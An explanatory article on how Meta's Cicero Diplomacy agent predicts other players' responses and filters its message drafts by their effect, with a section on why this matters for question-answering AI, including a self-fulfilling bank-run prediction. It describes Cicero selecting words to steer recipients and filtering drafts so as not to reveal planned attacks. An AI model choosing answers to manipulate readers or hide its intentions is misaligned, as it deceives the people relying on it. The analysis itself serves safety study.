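# How Diplomacy-playing AI plans its messages by predicting other players' responses

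## What does it mean for a system to choose its words for their effects?

Diplomacy is a strategy board game in which seven players each play a European great power before the First World War. It has no dice and almost no luck. Players spend most of the game talking, proposing alliances, trading favours and making promises they may or may not keep. Computer scientists have written negotiating programs for it since the 1980s. In 2022 a team at Meta presented Cicero, an agent that negotiates in ordinary English. In an online league, it scored more than twice the average of its human opponents. Before sending a message, Cicero can draft several versions, predict what the recipient would do after reading each one, and drop those that would hurt its own prospects. Choosing what to say using these predictions is called message planning. It matters outside the game because many AI systems now mainly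 answer questions and give advice, and people act on what they read.

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) includes a diagram of Cicero with an exchange that shows how much wording can affect another player's decision. Austria plans to move an army from Vienna into Bohemia. It suggests to Italy that they work together and asks for support from the Italian army in Tyrolia. Italy asks whether Austria would support an Italian unit into Bulgaria in return. Austria replies "Sure thing!" and names the order it has given to its army in Serbia. If Austria had given the same order but written only that it would think about Bulgaria, Italy would have had much less reason to use its army's turn to support the move into Bohemia.

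### The rules behind the request

Italy's help is worth asking for because one unit in Diplomacy cannot push another out of a province alone. Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023) gives every army and fleet the same strength, so an attack succeeds when two units act against one. The second unit can stay where it is and add its strength to the attack, which the rules call support. If a German army stands in Bohemia, the Austrian army in Vienna needs Italian support to dislodge it.

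A unit that supports another player's move gives up its own move for the turn, so a neighbour needs a reason to offer support. The support order must also match the supported move exactly. If Italy supports a move from Vienna to Bohemia but the Austrian army goes to Galicia, the support is wasted. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same moment, so nobody can wait to see what an ally does. Two players can coordinate their orders only by talking beforehand.

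These talks are mostly private, between two players at a time, and players may say anything and break any agreement. In one of the rulebook's examples, Russia promises Germany to move an army out of Prussia but leaves it there, blocking two German units that needed the space. Players compete for control of the map's 34 supply centres, each of which maintains one army or fleet, and a player who controls 18 wins outright. Since all players start at roughly equal strength, playing well largely means joining another power to attack a third, which *Introduction to Diplomacy* calls being "on the long side of the odds". The game with free negotiation is called full-press Diplomacy, while in no-press Diplomacy players send no messages.

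### Some terms from machine learning

Suppose a program has to write Austria's reply. The obvious tool is a language model, a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict how a text continues, and that uses those predictions to write piece by piece. A language model trained on Diplomacy conversations will produce a message that a Diplomacy player might write, but that doesn't necessarily mean the message will help Austria.

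To judge whether it helps, the program needs a policy for Italy, which is a probability for each action Italy might take. For instance, there may be a 70 per cent chance that Italy supports the move to Bohemia and a 30 per cent chance that it does something else. The program also needs the expected value of each situation that could result, which is a player's average final score from there, with each possible score weighted by its probability. Cicero's scores run from 0 to 1.0, where 1.0 is all the points in a game. A player who reaches 18 centres gets all the points. If nobody does so before the game's fixed end date, the players divide the points in proportion to the squares of their centre counts, so ten centres earn four times as much as five. With seven players, the average score is always one seventh, or about 0.143.

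Programs acquire policies and values in two main ways. In imitation learning, a program learns from records of human play to predict what a person would do in a given position. In reinforcement learning, it acts, receives a reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. It often practises against copies of itself, which researchers call self-play. Neither method alone is enough for Diplomacy. We can't expect a program trained only by imitation to play better than the people it copies. Bakhtin and colleagues found that a self-play algorithm with superhuman results in two-player versions of the game did poorly among several human players, because its way of playing did not fit the habits of potential allies.

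### Three ingredients of message planning

The rest of the subject is easier to follow if one takes message planning apart. The division that follows is an analytical device for comparing systems, and not one that Cicero's designers use themselves. It has three parts:

- a response model, which predicts what the recipient will do given a particular message;
- a score on the predicted outcome, which ranks some of the recipient's responses above others;
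- a selection step, which lets that score influence which message goes out.

In an example with invented numbers, Austria has two candidate messages, the vague reply about Bulgaria and the firm one. The response model predicts a 30 per cent chance of Italian support after the vague reply and 70 per cent after the firm one. Austria's expected value is 0.20 if the support comes and 0.12 if it does not. The vague reply is worth 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.12 = 0.144, and the firm reply is worth 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.12 = 0.176, so the selection step sends the firm one.

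The program needs the response model, the score and the selection step to plan its messages. Without the response model, the two drafts would look equally good, because both go with the same Austrian orders. Without the score, the program could predict that the firm reply makes support more likely, but would have no basis for preferring support. Without the selection step, it could calculate both numbers and still send whichever draft the language model wrote first.

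Cicero contains all three as separate pieces of software. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter that predicts the recipient's policy after each candidate message, calculates how well Cicero's planned move would do against that policy, and discards the messages that score worst. The filter's stated purpose is to influence the recipient's policy to Cicero's benefit.

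Speakers often predict how listeners will respond without choosing their words to produce a particular response. A weather forecaster who announces a 70 per cent chance of rain can predict fairly well that many listeners will take an umbrella and that the organisers of an outdoor concert may cancel. So the forecaster has a response model, perhaps a very good one. But the figure comes from the measurements and would be 70 per cent however listeners responded. A salesperson may understand people no better than the forecaster does, but earns a commission if the customer buys, and so picks the pitch that makes a purchase likely.

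Some cases fall in between. A forecaster with concert tickets ranks the outcomes, preferring that the concert go ahead, but may still report an honest estimate of a 70 per cent chance of rain. All three parts are present only if the forecaster lowers the figure to 50 to help the concert go ahead. A listener cannot detect this from the bulletin alone, and would need to see how the forecaster arrived at the number or compare many bulletins with the weather that followed.

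A system can plan its messages without lying. An official who words a flood warning so that people leave their homes predicts a response, prefers it and chooses words to bring it about, and every word may be true. Brown and colleagues similarly write that an agent using their technique to steer a conversation towards a goal might teach its partner a new skill or defraud the partner of money. Which of these happens depends on what the score rewards and what limits apply to the candidate messages.

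Effects can shape a system's choice of words even if the system does not predict them when it speaks. For example, a salesperson who never thinks about customers' reactions might, over the years, keep the phrases that sold and drop the ones that did not. Reinforcement learning can shape a language model in the same way if the reward depends on how people react. Cicero's parts are easy to find because its designers built them separately, but the lack of a response model in another system's code does not show that effects play no part in its choice of words.

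### Why this matters for systems that answer questions

An answerer here means an AI system whose only output is answers or advice to people. An older, more ambitious version of the idea is the oracle, a proposed AI of great ability that its builders would allow only to answer questions. The hope is that a system with no direct control over anything would be safer than one that acts in the world. This depends partly on the system choosing answers only because they are correct, so that people still decide what happens next. If it chooses answers for what people will do after reading them, it is acting in the world through its readers.

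Even a system scored only on accuracy can come to choose its words for their effects. Suppose that depositors ask a widely trusted system whether a certain bank will fail this month, and that present evidence puts the chance at 10 per cent. If the system predicts that the bank will survive, depositors stay calm and the prediction is right 90 per cent of the time. If it predicts that the bank will fail, depositors rush to withdraw their money and the prediction is right 97 per cent of the time. A system that ignores its own influence will predict survival, but one that accounts for this influence and picks the answer most likely to be correct will predict failure and help to cause it. It will do so even though nobody gave it a goal concerning banks.

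An answerer can use knowledge of its effects to help the person asking. It could use a response model to warn them that publication might start a run on the bank, and it would give poor advice if it could not foresee how a reader might misunderstand it. The danger in the example comes from combining the response model with a score and a selection step, and several designs for safer oracles try to separate them. So for any particular answerer, it matters whether it represents the effects of its answers and what it uses that representation for.

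### What Diplomacy can measure, and where it misleads

When a system answers a question, we usually don't know what the reader would have done without the answer. Diplomacy allows a better estimate because players can record their plans before they talk. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) asked human players to enter their planned moves before each round of talks, then compared these with their final orders. They count a message as persuasion if the move it suggests is in the recipient's final orders but was not in the original plan. In their example, England urges Germany to move a fleet into Sweden and promises to support it. If Germany had planned to move to the North Sea but then orders the move to Sweden, England's message counts as persuasion. Comparing the moves speakers say they will make with their own final orders likewise shows which promises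 they didn't keep.

This is good but imperfect evidence by the standards of research on persuasion. Germany may have changed its mind because of something France said in another conversation, and England would still get the credit under the definition.

The comparison requires the early plans, which archives of ordinary games lack. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, had a language model label messages from human games for eight tactics, including discussing moves, giving reasons and building rapport. Each tactic was positively correlated with gains in supply centres over the year. The strongest correlation, for discussing moves, was 0.24, which corresponds to about 6 per cent of the variation in gains. But a player who is doing well may have more allies to write to and more joint attacks to arrange, so we cannot tell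 from these correlations whether the messages contributed to the success.

Diplomacy is also a less natural model of an answerer because its speakers and recipients are rivals. Only one player can reach 18 centres, and the points in a game add up to a fixed total. Two players can still gain together at the expense of a third, which is why alliances form and also why they tend not to last. In *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015) quote an exchange in which the player controlling Germany offered support to Austria, a long-standing ally, and laid out a joint campaign. Austria answered, "Sounds like a perfect plan!" and then invaded German territory.

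A patient who asks about a drug, or a student who asks about a proof, is not normally competing with whoever answers. This difference skews the comparison with Diplomacy in both directions. A Diplomacy agent scored on its own points has a constant incentive to mislead, which an adviser scored on the patient's health would lack. But Diplomacy players know that the person writing to them wants to win, and they discount what they read. People who ask questions are often much less guarded, so an equally skilled message planner might influence them more.

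## What does Cicero compute before it writes a message?

A planning program determines what a message should propose before Cicero's language model writes it. The program predicts how every player will move, chooses orders for Cicero, and then picks orders for the recipient that would benefit Cicero. The language model turns these two sets of orders into a message. *CICERO* (2022), Meta AI's announcement of the system, gives an example in which Cicero plays France. If the plan has England supporting a French move into Burgundy, the language model might write a message asking whether England will give that support this turn.

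### Predicting moves from the board and the conversation

The planning program starts with a model trained on human games to imitate how people play. The model uses the board, the recent orders and Cicero's conversations to predict the orders of all seven players. For each player, it assigns probabilities to moves, where a move is a complete set of orders for all of that player's units. These probabilities are called the player's anchor policy. If Italy has just promised to support Austria into Bohemia, Italy's anchor policy will normally give that support a higher probability than it did before the promise.

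Players usually have far too many moves for a program to examine them all. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an average of 26 valid orders per unit, so a player with five units has nearly 12 million combinations. Cicero narrows these to 35 per player. According to Brown and colleagues, it draws 30 moves from the anchor policy and another 30 from a policy that Meta trained by self-play and that ignores the conversation. The second batch can include strong moves that people seldom make. Cicero then keeps the 35 moves with the highest anchor probability, so even a strong move is dropped if it is too unlike human play.

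An agent that only imitated human players would be easy to exploit. In Meta AI's example, a player tells the agent they are glad it agreed to move its unit out of Paris. In the human games, such messages appear only when the players had agreed to the move, so a model that treats the message as a cause of the move may predict that the unit will leave, even if leaving would be a blunder. To avoid this, the planning program also takes into account what each player stands to gain.

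### Adjusting the prediction for self-interest

An algorithm called piKL makes this adjustment. It assumes that each player wants a high expected value but also tends to play as people usually do in that situation. In symbols, player i looks for the policy that maximises

Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ · KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

where

- πᵢ is player i's policy, and π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of all the other players;
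- uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) is player i's expected value if everyone follows those policies;
- τᵢ is player i's anchor policy;
- KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far πᵢ has moved away from τᵢ;
- λ, the anchor strength, is a number from zero upwards that sets the price of moving away.

The program calculates the divergence by summing πᵢ(a) · log(πᵢ(a) / τᵢ(a)) over all moves a. The sum is zero if the two policies are identical and large if πᵢ puts a lot of probability on moves that are rare under the anchor policy.

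Suppose that Italy has promised to support Austria, and that the anchor policy gives an 80 per cent chance of support and a 20 per cent chance that Italy attacks the Austrian centre of Trieste instead. Suppose also that support is worth 0.15 to Italy and the attack 0.20. (All these numbers are invented.) With λ at 0.03, Italy gets a total of 0.160 by following the anchor policy, since it incurs no penalty. If it always attacks, its expected value is 0.20 but the penalty is 0.048, which leaves 0.152. The best policy is to attack 57 per cent of the time, which gives a total of 0.169.

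piKL finds this policy with a simple rule:

πᵢ(a) ∝ τᵢ(a) · exp(Qᵢ(a) / λ)

Here Qᵢ(a) is the expected value of move a for player i, given the current predictions for the other players. The sign ∝ means that the program calculates the right-hand side for every move and then scales the results to add up to 1. At the policy that maximizes Uᵢ, shifting a little probability from one move to another cannot raise Uᵢ, so Qᵢ(a) − λ · log(πᵢ(a) / τᵢ(a)) must be the same for every move. Solving for πᵢ(a) gives the rule.

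If one move is worth exactly λ more than another, piKL multiplies the odds of the better move by e, or about 2.7. The larger λ is, the more valuable a move must be, relative to the alternatives, to shift the prediction away from the human-like anchor policy. In the example, Italy gains 0.05 by attacking, and the prediction depends on λ as follows.

| λ | Predicted chance that Italy attacks |
|---|---|
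| 0.3 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 29% |
| 0.03 | 57% |
| 0.01 | 97% |
| 0.003 | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | over 99.9% |

The table treats the values of Italy's moves as fixed, but in the game they depend on what the other players do, and the other players' best moves depend on Italy. piKL therefore works in rounds. In each round, it applies the rule using the latest predictions, then averages the new policy with those from earlier rounds. After t rounds, the newest policy has a weight of 1/t in the average. Bakhtin and colleagues note that this process provably converges to an equilibrium, where no player could do better by switching policy after accounting for the penalty.

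The values come from a neural network that estimates every player's final score from the board one turn ahead. Meta trained it by self-play, with a penalty like piKL's for straying from human play. It doesn't take messages as input, because simulating whole conversations during self-play would have taken too much computing time. When Brown and colleagues replaced the network with one trained only on human games, Cicero's average score against six imitation agents fell from 32.0 to 25.8 per cent of the points.

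*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) provides good evidence that piKL can make play stronger without making it less human. In tests on no-press Diplomacy, piKL with λ at 0.1 predicted people's orders about as well as pure imitation did, and it scored 1.4 times as much when it played against six copies of the imitation policy. With λ at 0.001, it scored higher and predicted people's orders better than a search with no anchor.

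Brown and colleagues write that piKL models strong human players better than imitation does in several games, including Diplomacy. The Diplomacy claim is stronger than what Jacob and colleagues found. In their tests, piKL predicted players clearly better than imitation did in chess and Go, but only matched it in Diplomacy. Their Diplomacy tests also had no messages, so they did not measure how well piKL predicts a player who has just made a promise.

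### Why Cicero predicts one player at a time

In no-press Diplomacy, everyone sees the same information, so a program can run piKL for all seven players at once. When players talk privately, this gives wrong predictions. For example, if Cicero plays Italy and discusses a move to Venice with Austria, a single calculation for all players would adjust France's predicted policy to the Venice plan, even though France can't know about it.

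Cicero runs a separate calculation for each of the other six players to predict that player's policy. To predict Austria's, it runs 256 rounds of piKL between itself and Austria, using anchor policies for both that reflect their conversation. In each round, it draws a move for itself and one for Austria, and fills in orders for the other five players from the self-play policy that ignores conversations. The value network then estimates what the resulting position is worth to Cicero and to Austria.

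In each round of these calculations, Cicero draws a λ at random for each of the two players from six values between 0.001 and 0.3, roughly those in the table above. Bakhtin and colleagues, in their work on the no-press game, suggest reading each λ as a type of player. A player with a high λ does what people usually do after such a conversation, while one with a low λ chooses the moves with the highest expected value. Italy's type is unknown, so Cicero's prediction is a mixture of all six. Averaging the six rows of the table gives a 68 per cent chance that Italy attacks Trieste, compared with 20 per cent under the anchor policy alone.

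Cicero also handles lies this way. Italy's promise raises the probability of support in the anchor policy, and piKL lowers that probability again if Italy would gain by breaking its word. Cicero has no component that judges whether the promise is sincere.

Cicero's designers made two further adjustments to λ. They had noticed informally that people seem less sensitive to a given difference in value when the outcome is very uncertain, so the program estimates how much a player's prospects vary over 100 simulated continuations and raises λ when they vary more. If the standard deviation is 0.10, twice what is typical at the start of a game, λ roughly doubles. On the first turn, the program also multiplies λ by ten so that the openings it predicts and plays roughly match the usual variety among human players.

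### How Cicero chooses its own move

Cicero now has a separate prediction for each of the six other players, but their moves are not independent. Suppose France is equally likely to move to the Ruhr or to Munich, and Germany is equally likely to support either move. If they chose independently, Germany would support the wrong move half the time. But if they have talked in private, they have probably agreed on one move. Cicero cannot read their conversation, though it can allow for the likely coordination.

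Cicero draws 1,000 combinations of moves for the other six players from its separate predictions for each player, and gives each combination a weight. The weight is the combination's probability under the self-play policy, which models all players jointly, divided by the probability it would have if that policy's predictions for each player were independent. For example, if the joint policy gives the pair "France to Munich, Germany supports Munich" a probability of 45 per cent, and independence would give it 25 per cent, its weight is 1.8. A mismatched pair with a joint probability of 5 per cent and the same 25 per cent under independence gets a weight of 0.2, so it counts for much less.

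Cicero then picks the move a that maximises

uᵢ(a, π₋ᵢ) + λ · log τᵢ(a)

with λ set to 0.003. This is a best response, meaning the move that does best against the predicted behaviour of the others, with a small bonus for moves that a person would be likely to make after the same conversations. The bonus is small enough to act mainly as a tie-breaker. If one move has a tenth of the anchor probability of another, it needs to be worth only about 0.007 more to win, or about a twentieth of an average player's score. The result is that what Cicero has said influences its orders, but a modest gain can outweigh it.

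Cicero allows for opponents who mostly follow human habit, while its own play is closer to pure self-interest. Bakhtin and colleagues tested this combination in the no-press game with two versions of an agent called Diplodocus. In games among AI agents, the two versions scored 29 and 28 per cent, while an agent trained to do as well as possible against a pure imitation model scored 18 per cent. One explanation they offer is that people make fewer terrible moves than an imitation model predicts, which hurts a strategy that relies on those mistakes. Against human players, the two versions scored 27 and 26 per cent and the other agent scored 23 per cent. Each of these figures has a standard error of 4 points, so chance could account for this smaller gap.

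### Turning a plan into words

The language model receives the plan as an intent. Bakhtin and colleagues define the intent of a message as the moves that the sender and recipient would most likely make, on this turn and the next few, if neither wrote anything after that message. In practice, it is a list of orders for the two players. In the opening example of Austria and Italy, the intent includes orders for the Austrian army in Vienna to move to Bohemia and for the Italian army in Tyrolia to support that move.

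Changing the intent changes Cicero's message, even when the board and earlier messages stay the same. In one position, Cicero plays England. If the intent is for an English army to move to Belgium with French support, Cicero asks France for that support. If the intent is for England to help France take Belgium, Cicero offers France its support.

With this division of labour, the language model does not need to determine which moves are legal or wise. In a Reddit discussion in December 2022, the user ClayStep noted that the language model had suggested good moves to a human player and wondered whether it could also choose Cicero's own moves. Cicero's developers, posting as MetaAI_Official, replied that the planning program had found the suggested moves and passed them to the language model in an intent.

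### Labelling 12.9 million messages

Training the language model to write from an intent required examples of messages paired with intents. Meta had 12.9 million messages from 40,408 human games, but the players had not recorded the intent behind each message, so the developers had to infer the intents automatically.

The orders that the two players gave at the end of the turn are unreliable labels for their messages, because some players lie and others change their plans as they talk. In one example, England offers to support a French army in Belgium. France replies that the army is moving to Holland, and England agrees to support that move instead. If the final orders served as the label, England's first message would appear to be about Holland, which neither player had mentioned yet.

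Meta trained an intent model, which predicts two players' orders from their conversation. To keep it from learning from lies, the developers removed turns on which a player had probably deceived someone from its training data. If a player breaks a promise, the victim is more likely to start the following turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". The developers used a dialogue model to estimate the probability of such complaints after each turn, and dropped the 5 per cent of turns with the highest scores.

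The trained intent model then labelled each message using the conversation only up to that point, so later changes of plan could not affect the label. The developers also added two invented messages to the end of that conversation, one from each player, saying "I've entered those orders." This made the model predict the orders that would follow if both sides accepted what the message proposed. With these additions, the label for England's first message has the French army staying in Belgium with English support.

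Brown and colleagues tested the method on 194 messages they had labelled by hand. A basic version of the intent model predicted the orders in the message 77 per cent of the time. Starting from a model already trained on Diplomacy conversations raised this to 87 per cent, adding the invented agreements raised it to 93, and removing probable lies raised it to 97. The last increase amounts to about eight messages. A prediction counted as correct if it contained the orders mentioned in the message, so the other orders in an intent could be wrong without affecting the score.

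Because of this labelling, an intent describes what a message proposes, whether or not the players carried it out. The intent model learned from turns on which people mostly did as they said, so it would normally label a human player's false promise to support Italy with the promised support. So when the planning program supplies Cicero's real orders, the language model tends to write a message that fits them.

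### Choosing the recipient's half of the intent

Cicero's own half of the intent is the move it currently plans to make. Bakhtin and colleagues say that this choice makes Cicero as honest as possible and helps it coordinate with allies. The choice also risks revealing an attack to the victim. Cicero later filters its finished drafts, partly to catch such leaks.

For the recipient's half, Cicero first lists the moves that are reasonably likely under both the piKL policy for the recipient and the imitation intent model, which predicts what moves a human player would bring up next in the conversation. A move makes the list if each model gives it at least a tenth of the probability of that model's top move. Cicero then picks the listed move with the highest expected value for Cicero itself, assuming that it carries out its own planned orders, even if another move is more likely.

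The table below applies the rule to Austria and Italy, again with invented numbers. Cicero plays Austria and plans to move to Bohemia.

| Italy's possible move | Probability under piKL | Probability under the imitation intent model | Cicero's expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold in Tyrolia | 50% | 40% | 0.14 |
| Attack Munich | 33% | 24% | 0.16 |
| Support Austria into Bohemia | 15% | 35% | 0.18 |
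| Withdraw to Venice | 2% | 1% | 0.20 |

A move can go into the intent only if its probability is at least 5 per cent under piKL and at least 4 per cent under the imitation intent model. The withdrawal to Venice would be best for Cicero, but it falls below both thresholds. Of the three moves left, support into Bohemia is worth the most to Cicero, so it goes into the intent. The language model then writes to Italy about supporting the attack, although Italy is more than three times as likely to hold as to give that support, according to Cicero's predictions.

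To decide what to propose to another player, such as Italy, Cicero searches through the moves Italy might plausibly make, picks the one that would benefit Cicero most, and writes a message proposing it. Italy's interests affect which moves Cicero considers, because piKL gives more probability to moves that are good for Italy, but they do not affect the final choice among those moves. Cicero can also consider a move because people often make it in that situation, even if it is a mistake. Cicero will therefore often propose plans that benefit both sides, but the rule does not guarantee this.

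The two probability tests also help keep Cicero's messages reliable, because the language model was trained on typical human proposals and writes less reliably about unusual ones. If no move passes both tests, Cicero uses the imitation intent model's top prediction. It also uses that model to predict both players' moves for the following turns, since the position is then too uncertain to justify more planning.

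The rule covers only part of message planning as defined earlier. It has a score and a selection step, but it predicts Italy's behaviour from the conversation so far, without the message Cicero is about to send. The program therefore never calculates how much more likely Italy is to support the attack if Cicero asks. Bakhtin and colleagues also acknowledge that Cicero considers dialogue only in terms of the current turn's moves, and does not model how a message might affect its relationship with another player over the rest of the game.

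### How a reply changes the plan

Cicero repeats this planning whenever it sends or receives a message. In the online league, players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and Cicero needed 10 to 30 seconds to produce a message, so Meta used a separate machine for each conversation to help it keep up. When time runs out, Cicero submits the last orders it planned, so a late message from one player can change orders that Cicero has already described to another.

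Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the effect of replies with a game in which Cicero plays France and is stuck in a fight with England. Both would benefit from ending the fight, and Cicero has just suggested doing so, so that England can concentrate on Russia and France on Italy. The researchers then give Cicero three different replies.

If England agrees to leave the English Channel as long as the French fleet returns to the North Atlantic, Cicero, playing France, predicts an 85 per cent chance that England will withdraw to the North Sea. Cicero then pulls its fleet back as agreed and starts moving its armies away from the coast. If England replies that it can't trust France after fighting all game, Cicero predicts about a 90 per cent chance that England will attack. Cicero then keeps its armies on the coast and uses its fleet to attack Edinburgh.

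In the remaining version, England agrees to leave the Channel if France also moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland. Cicero still withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies on the coast, because moving them would leave it too exposed.

This example shows both parts of the calculation. The friendly and hostile replies produce different anchor policies for England, and Cicero's best response changes with them. The greedy reply should also make the armies more likely to leave under Cicero's own anchor policy, since people who have this kind of conversation often make the moves they discuss. But with λ at 0.003, that adds very little to the move's score, and the expected loss from an undefended coast is larger. The researchers chose this position to show how the mechanism works, so we can't infer from it how often Cicero judges such offers correctly.

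### Do intents improve the messages?

Bakhtin and colleagues compared Cicero's language model with two simpler versions. One was given only the conversation, and the other was given the conversation and the state of the game but no intents. Each model wrote messages for 126 situations from human games. Two expert players then judged whether each message fitted the state of the game, whether it fitted the agent's plan, and whether it was notably better than what an average person would write.

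| What the model received | Fits the game | Fits the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversation and game state | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| Conversation, game state and intents | 87% | 93% | 37% |

Intents made the biggest difference to whether messages fitted the plan: 117 of 126 did, compared with 105 without intents. This is expected, because the other two models had no access to the plan and could match it only by luck or by saying little. With intents, ten more messages counted as high quality. Four more fitted the game, a difference too small to mean much. The experts did not know which model had written each message, but they had co-written the study. They had also picked the situations for being interesting, so the percentages may not hold for ordinary moments in a game.

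USC ICT's *AI learns the art of Diplomacy* quotes Jonathan Gratch, an outside researcher, who pointed out that experts found about 10 per cent of Cicero's messages inconsistent with its plan or the game. He questioned how much the dialogue had contributed to Cicero's success, compared with the strategic planning. The 10 per cent refers to messages before filtering, so human opponents probably saw fewer errors. The ratings do not resolve Gratch's question, because they measure how good the messages look to experts, not how they affect Cicero's results against people. A more direct test would be to have people play against a version of Cicero without intents. The developers, writing as MetaAI_Official, said they had not tried this, because they expected such an agent to frustrate people and to be quickly recognisable as an AI.

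## How does Cicero score a message by its predicted effect?

Cicero's language model can write many different messages from the same intent. They can be warm or curt, and one may reveal a planned attack that another leaves out. Cicero therefore writes several drafts, runs them through a series of filters and sends one that passes. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, two of these filters choose messages for their effects on the recipient. The correspondence filter favours drafts that strengthen the recipient's belief that Cicero will make its planned move. The value filter favours drafts that shift the recipient's policy in Cicero's favour.

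Most of Cicero's filtering is simpler and doesn't depend on what the recipient might do after reading the message. Sixteen classifiers look for nonsense, such as references to moves that never happened. The developers trained them to tell real messages from ones they had damaged, for example by swapping "Paris" for "Picardy" or having a weak language model fill in missing words. In live games, these classifiers removed 53 per cent of drafts. Simple rules removed others, including repeated messages and drafts that mentioned time zones or previous games, which Cicero had no information about.

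### Checking a draft against Cicero's own plan

The language model sometimes writes a message that contradicts Cicero's intent. Suppose Cicero plays Austria and plans to move its army from Vienna to Bohemia, but the language model writes to Italy that the army will stay in Vienna. If Italy believes this, it will use its own army elsewhere, and the attack on Bohemia will fail without Italy's support.

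The correspondence filter checks for such contradictions using a model that predicts a player's orders from the board and the conversation. It calculates the probability of Cicero's planned move twice, once from the existing conversation and once with the draft added. If the draft lowers the probability by more than 0.5 percentage points, Cicero discards it. The message about staying in Vienna might lower the probability of the move to Bohemia from 40 to 10 per cent, so Cicero would discard it. A request for support into Bohemia would raise the probability and pass the filter.

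The developers chose the filter's threshold using 1,013 messages from five games between people and an early version of Cicero. Only 20 of these messages contradicted their intents. The filter caught 13 of the 20 (65 per cent), but it also removed about 240 of the other messages (24 per cent). So only about one in 20 of the messages it removed was a contradiction.

Removing these messages wastes little, because Cicero can write another draft. A Diplomacy expert who reviewed five games of Cicero against itself agreed that most of the removed messages were not clear contradictions, but found that many were poor dialogue or "generic waffle". One likely reason the filter removes empty messages is that people who plan a joint move usually mention it, so a message that doesn't mention the move makes it look a little less likely. In live games, the filter removed 18.78 per cent of drafts.

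The value filter estimates whether Cicero gains anything if Italy believes a message. The correspondence filter cannot do this because it estimates what the message suggests about Cicero's orders and does not predict Italy's.

### Scoring a draft by the recipient's likely response

The value filter puts each draft through four steps:

1. Cicero adds the draft to the end of the conversation, as if it had already sent it.
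2. The imitation model uses this longer conversation to produce a new anchor policy.
3. Cicero reruns piKL between itself and the recipient, which gives a new prediction of the recipient's orders.
4. Cicero calculates the expected value of its own planned move against that prediction. The result is the draft's score.

Cicero scores eight drafts in this way. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at least 0.007, or if the highest is at least 1.1 times the lowest, the filter discards the three drafts with the lowest scores and Cicero picks at random from the other five. Otherwise, the filter does nothing. The developers set these thresholds so that the filter would act about 15 per cent of the time.

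A difference of 0.007 is about 5 per cent of an average player's score. The ratio matters when Cicero is doing badly. If its expected value is only 0.03, a difference of 0.003 between drafts misses the first threshold but meets the second.

In step 3, the recipient responds to the range of moves that Cicero might plausibly make after such a conversation, without knowing which one Cicero plans. The calculation uses Cicero's actual plan only in step 4. Bakhtin and colleagues compare the situation to rock-paper-scissors, where a player who is about to play rock should not announce it. If the recipient in the calculation could respond to the real plan, Cicero would score every draft as if the recipient already knew it, and a message that revealed the plan would score no worse than one that kept it secret.

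### A worked example

This simplified example uses invented numbers. Cicero plays Austria and wants Italy to support its move into Bohemia. Italy can only support the move or refuse. Supporting is worth 0.15 to Italy and refusing is worth 0.16, so Italy does slightly better by refusing. The move is worth 0.20 to Cicero with Italy's support and 0.14 without it. λ is 0.03.

Suppose that one draft makes a firm offer of help elsewhere, and that the anchor policy then gives a 60 per cent chance of support. piKL adjusts the odds of support for Italy's self-interest:

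(0.60 / 0.40) × exp((0.15 − 0.16) / 0.03) = 1.5 × 0.717 ≈ 1.07

Odds of 1.07 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 0.52, so the draft's score is 0.52 × 0.20 + 0.48 × 0.14 = 0.171.

A vaguer draft leads to an anchor probability of only 35 per cent, which the same calculation lowers to about 28 per cent. Its score is 0.28 × 0.20 + 0.72 × 0.14 = 0.157. The scores differ by 0.014, twice the threshold, so the filter applies. If the other six drafts fall between these two, the full set might look like this.

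| Draft | Support under the anchor policy | Support after piKL | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (firm offer) | 60% | 52% | 0.171 | Kept |
| B | 58% | 50% | 0.170 | Kept |
| C | 55% | 47% | 0.168 | Kept |
| D | 52% | 44% | 0.166 | Kept |
| E | 50% | 42% | 0.165 | Kept |
| F | 45% | 37% | 0.162 | Discarded |
| G | 40% | 32% | 0.159 | Discarded |
| H (vague reply) | 35% | 28% | 0.157 | Discarded |

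The real filter averages over all six values of λ. This makes wording matter less, because a player with a very low λ will almost always refuse, whichever draft they receive. With this averaging, the chance of support is 35 per cent after draft A and 19 per cent after draft H. The scores become 0.161 and 0.151, which are still far enough apart for the filter to act.

### Why Cicero doesn't send the best draft

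In the table, Cicero is as likely to send draft E as draft A. The five remaining drafts have an average score of 0.168, compared with 0.165 for all eight and 0.171 for the best one, so the filter achieves about half of the possible improvement. The share is usually smaller. If the scores of eight drafts follow a bell curve, discarding the worst three raises the expected score by 0.55 standard deviations, while sending the best would raise it by 1.42.

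Bakhtin and colleagues write that they deliberately rejected only low-scoring drafts, to prevent the largest blunders without restricting Cicero's dialogue too much. They also wanted to avoid acting on tiny differences between scores, which may be due to error. Meta AI's announcement describes this stage as filtering messages to "maximize value", which is too strong.

Errors in the scores are a good reason for caution even when the differences are larger. A program that always picks the highest of eight uncertain scores will tend to pick one that is too high. If an odd phrase made the imitation model predict support that no real player would give, drafts with that phrase could be chosen every time. Under Cicero's rule, such a draft has only a one in five chance of being sent when the filter acts. The drawback is that Cicero often sends a message it predicts will work less well than another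 it has already written.

### What happens when Cicero plans an attack

The developers built the value filter largely to stop Cicero from leaking its intent to attack the player it is writing to.

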